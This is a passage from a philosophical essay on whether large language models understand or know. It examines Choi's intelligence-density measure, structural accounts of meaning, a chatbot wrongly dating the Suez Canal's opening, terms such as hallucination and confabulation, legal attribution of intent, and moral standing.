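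Test results are weaker evidence of understanding when the model may have seen the questions in training. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 matched people on published tests of whether it could follow a character's false beliefs, but critics pointed out that these tests were probably in its training data. Michal Kosinski then had an assistant write forty new tests, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Other researchers found that large models passed a harder test, about what one character thinks another believes, but sometimes failed when the researchers changed it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better, but researchers still need new questions to test any model trained on the published ones.

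### Knowing without understanding

Choi turns the difference between a table and a method into a measure, which he calls intelligence density:

I = log N / C

A system memorises if the length of its complete description, C, has to grow with the number of independent outputs it can produce, N. It "knows" a domain if C stays fixed while N grows without limit. Two outputs are independent if having one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly.

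For example, a multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits. With another 100 bits of rules for splitting up numbers and carrying, the same table can multiply numbers of any length. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 6.6n, so

I ≈ 6.6n / 800

This is about 0.008 for single-digit numbers and 8 for thousand-digit numbers, and it keeps rising. A circuit that adds numbers of a fixed width doesn't know addition in this sense, because wider numbers require more gates.

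Choi uses "understanding" to mean building or changing the mechanism that produces the answers. A man who multiplies by fixed rules knows multiplication, but whether learning the rules involved any understanding is a separate question. Choi applies the same distinction to current language models. Their fixed weights generalise over many domains, so the models know those domains, whether or not their training involved understanding.

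This distinction between applying a method and inventing one is real, but it seems both too strict and too generous as an account of understanding. A mechanic can understand a gearbox she couldn't have designed, and natural selection built the mechanisms in our brains without understanding anything. Choi leaves a full theory of understanding to later work, which would have to deal with both cases.

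Choi's notion of knowing also faces a problem. A machine that always adds one too many has a short rule and unlimited outputs, so it meets the criterion as well as a correct adding machine does. Choi accepts that the measure doesn't include correctness, and says that the domain determines which outputs are correct. If the domain is addition, the machine is wrong. But this assumes that something has already determined that the machine should be adding, which is what Kripke's sceptic questioned.

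### Meaning without experience

Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi apply the word "understanding" more broadly. They argue that people who deny that machines understand confuse meaning with the conscious experience of accessing it. They distinguish between symbols (physical marks), the information symbols carry, and meaning. For example, the numbers on a thermometer carry information, but they become meaningful only when something connects them to expectations and possible actions.

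On their view, meaning consists in relations of this kind, which can exist without anyone experiencing them. When Évariste Galois introduced the mathematical notion of a group, his definition had many consequences that nobody had yet thought of. Mathematicians later became conscious of some of these consequences, which were already true. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi infer that a system understands if it is sensitive to such relations, whether or not it feels anything. They accept that the Chinese room as Searle described it doesn't understand Chinese, because its rulebook contains no model of how concepts are related. They think language models do have such a model, since they can translate an unpublished poem or continue a text they have never processed. They think understanding doesn't have to be conscious, just as a person can dance without being aware of each step, and a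 robot can dance without being aware of anything.

Penrose could accept nearly all of this. The example of groups shows that mathematical truths don't depend on anyone's awareness of them, but it doesn't show that anything understands them while nobody is aware of them. A group theory textbook contains many of the same relations without understanding them. So the argument depends on the claim that sensitivity to meaning is enough for understanding, which Penrose denies. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi answer that once we see meaning as structural, we have no independent criterion for calling a model's understanding fake. But someone can think that meaning is structural and still think that grasping it requires experience. Both writers concede that reserving "understanding" for conscious activity would be legitimate, though they think their own usage explains more.

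Their case is strongest for words like "canal" and weakest for words like "red". They discuss Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. They say that when she first sees red, she gains a new way of accessing what she already understood, not a new layer of meaning. Many people would say she now understands "red" better. Even they allow, in a footnote, that her first experience of colour gives her some "meaningful content".

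They also appeal to statistics. If one ranks the words in a text by frequency and treats the ranks as energy levels, the words are distributed like identical particles in a gas close to absolute zero. They report finding this pattern in texts by both people and language models, and take it as a sign that human and artificial cognition have converged. But they admit that a program that pasted together pieces of old texts would also produce the pattern, and that their main argument doesn't depend on this evidence.

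### A false date

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened, and the chatbot answers "1859" with no sign of doubt. Work on the canal began that year, but it opened in 1869. No author in the table discusses this example, so each entry applies the author's general view to it.

| Position | What the false date is | Does the chatbot understand? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable ability | False output | Yes, if such errors are rare enough |
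| Inner model | Misrepresentation if an internal state has the wrong year, otherwise false output | Yes, as far as its model is accurate |
| Felt grasp | False output, or at most misrepresentation | No, unless it is conscious |
| Intentional stance | Misapprehension, if "it thinks the canal opened in 1859" predicts its other answers | Yes, as far as such predictions succeed |
| Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi | Misrepresentation that nobody experiences | Yes, without consciousness |
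| Choi | False output, by the standard of the domain | It may know the subject, but understanding is a separate matter |
| Rescher on machine error | Malfunction | He doesn't make this the test |

"Malfunction" is a poor word for this case. The hardware and the program may have worked perfectly, and the year 1859 appears so often in texts about the canal that a network trained to predict text might well produce it. The answer is a malfunction only if we count giving true answers as part of what the designers built the chatbot to do.

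As with its claim about Sydney, the chatbot's other answers could help to decide whether it has misrepresented the canal or only produced false output. If it also says that ships could use the canal in 1865, the wrong year probably affects several of its answers. Those who credit the chatbot with the most understanding also attribute the more serious error, misrepresentation, to it, because a system must have a view about the canal for that view to be false.

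The example also shows that Choi's measure suits skills such as multiplication better than single facts. No short rule yields the year a canal opened, so a person has to memorise it. By Choi's criterion, memorising is the opposite of knowing, but we would ordinarily say that someone who has memorised the date knows it.

### "Hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit"

People usually call an answer like this a hallucination. A person who hallucinates seems to perceive something that isn't there, so the word suggests a conscious experience. It also suggests that something unusual has happened. But the chatbot wasn't looking at anything, and it produces true and false dates by the same kind of computation. Choi says that hallucination and creativity are the same capacity, which different evaluators judge differently. That is right about a date in a novel, but someone who asks when a real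 canal opened has already chosen to judge the answer by whether it is true.

"Confabulation" comes from neurology and psychiatry, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented details and believe them. The word doesn't imply that the speaker perceives anything, and it fits the finding that a chatbot may invent an answer when features for a familiar name suppress its tendency to decline to answer. But it does imply that the speaker has a memory with a gap in it and believes what it says. Those who think that a language model has no beliefs can use the word only as a comparison.

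In *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguishes a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, from a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Haugeland similarly complained that computers don't give a damn. But a bullshitter is a person with aims, such as impressing an audience, who could have cared about the truth. Indifference alone doesn't make something a bullshitter, since a stone is indifferent to the truth too. If a model has no aims, the charge applies better to a company that releases it without caring whether its answers are true. And if training can make a model decline questions it would probably get wrong, something in the model responds to the risk of error, whether or not we call this caring.

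"False output" is the safest term when nobody has examined the model, because it requires the fewest assumptions about the speaker. The term would be too weak if the error passed Harding's test, meaning that correcting an internal state corrected the answer.

### Relying on an answer

Someone who wants to know when a canal opened needs only a chatbot that is usually right about dates, whether or not it understands canals. A printed almanac would do as well. Block's lookup table would be perfectly trustworthy if its programmers had made no mistakes. A historian who understands the period thoroughly may still have a poor memory for dates.

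An inner model matters more when someone relies on a system to answer questions it hasn't been tested on. A chatbot that represents how locks work is more likely to give good advice about an unusual lock than one that has only picked up common phrases about locks. But an inner model can also make errors harder to notice. If a false year guides all the chatbot's answers about the canal, the answers will agree with one another, and a user who checks them only by asking the chatbot more questions may become more confident in a falsehood. She would do better to consult a source that doesn't depend on the same model.

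Confidence is also poor evidence by itself. When a person sounds certain, we can often assume she has some reason and would be embarrassed to be wrong. A chatbot's confident tone may reflect only how people write about dates. Someone has to check how often it is right when it sounds sure.

### Intention in law

If a user loses money by relying on an AI system, a court may have to decide whose act caused the loss. Gervais and Nay argue that it can do so without deciding whether the system has a mind, because intent in law has never depended only on what goes on in someone's head. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed that he was joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. American law also recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" that no human reviews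 at the time, and finds the necessary intent in the decision to use such a system. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, although corporations have no minds.

Gervais and Nay separate three issues: an entity's legal status, such as whether it is a person with rights; the attribution of intent and responsibility to it; and the insurance and regulation that manage risk. Courts could treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose after considering five factors: how far it acts on its own initiative, whether it persists with a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it is deployed. The same conduct might count as intentional in tort law but not in criminal law.

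As evidence of persistence, Gervais and Nay describe fifty trials in which an AI agent had to build a web server while the experimenters introduced missing files, permission errors and other obstacles. The agent tried new approaches and sometimes gave up, but it never replaced its goal with a different one. They say courts infer purpose from this kind of behaviour, but they don't claim that the agent wanted anything. Since the experimenters had assigned the goal, the agent's persistence could also be a sign of how well it followed instructions.

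Gervais and Nay argue that this differs from making the system a legal person, because a legal person acquires a whole set of rights and duties, whereas attribution applies to one legal question at a time and leaves people and companies responsible. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death case about a chatbot and a young user, a federal court in Florida refused at an early stage to treat the dispute as one about protected speech. Gervais and Nay read the court as focusing on how the company had designed the chatbot and what harm was foreseeable, and as not treating the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive.

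Such rulings don't show that machines have original intentionality. A court may attribute intent to a company's chatbot to protect customers who relied on it, and that reason would be just as good if the chatbot worked from Block's lookup table.

### Moral standing

A being has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it and not merely damage someone's property. A newborn baby understands almost nothing but has moral standing, and most people think this is because it can suffer. A system could understand canals, in the sense that it has an ability, has an inner model or predicts successfully, without being able to suffer. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, who credit language models with genuine understanding, take no position on whether a machine could become conscious.

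Evidence that a system lacks understanding doesn't settle its moral standing either, because a creature that could feel pain might understand nothing about canals. Some philosophers think that having goals of one's own could be enough for moral standing, even without experience. They would still have to show that a system's goals are its own in the relevant sense. Its correct answers about canals can't show that, and neither can a court's decision to treat its conduct as intentional.
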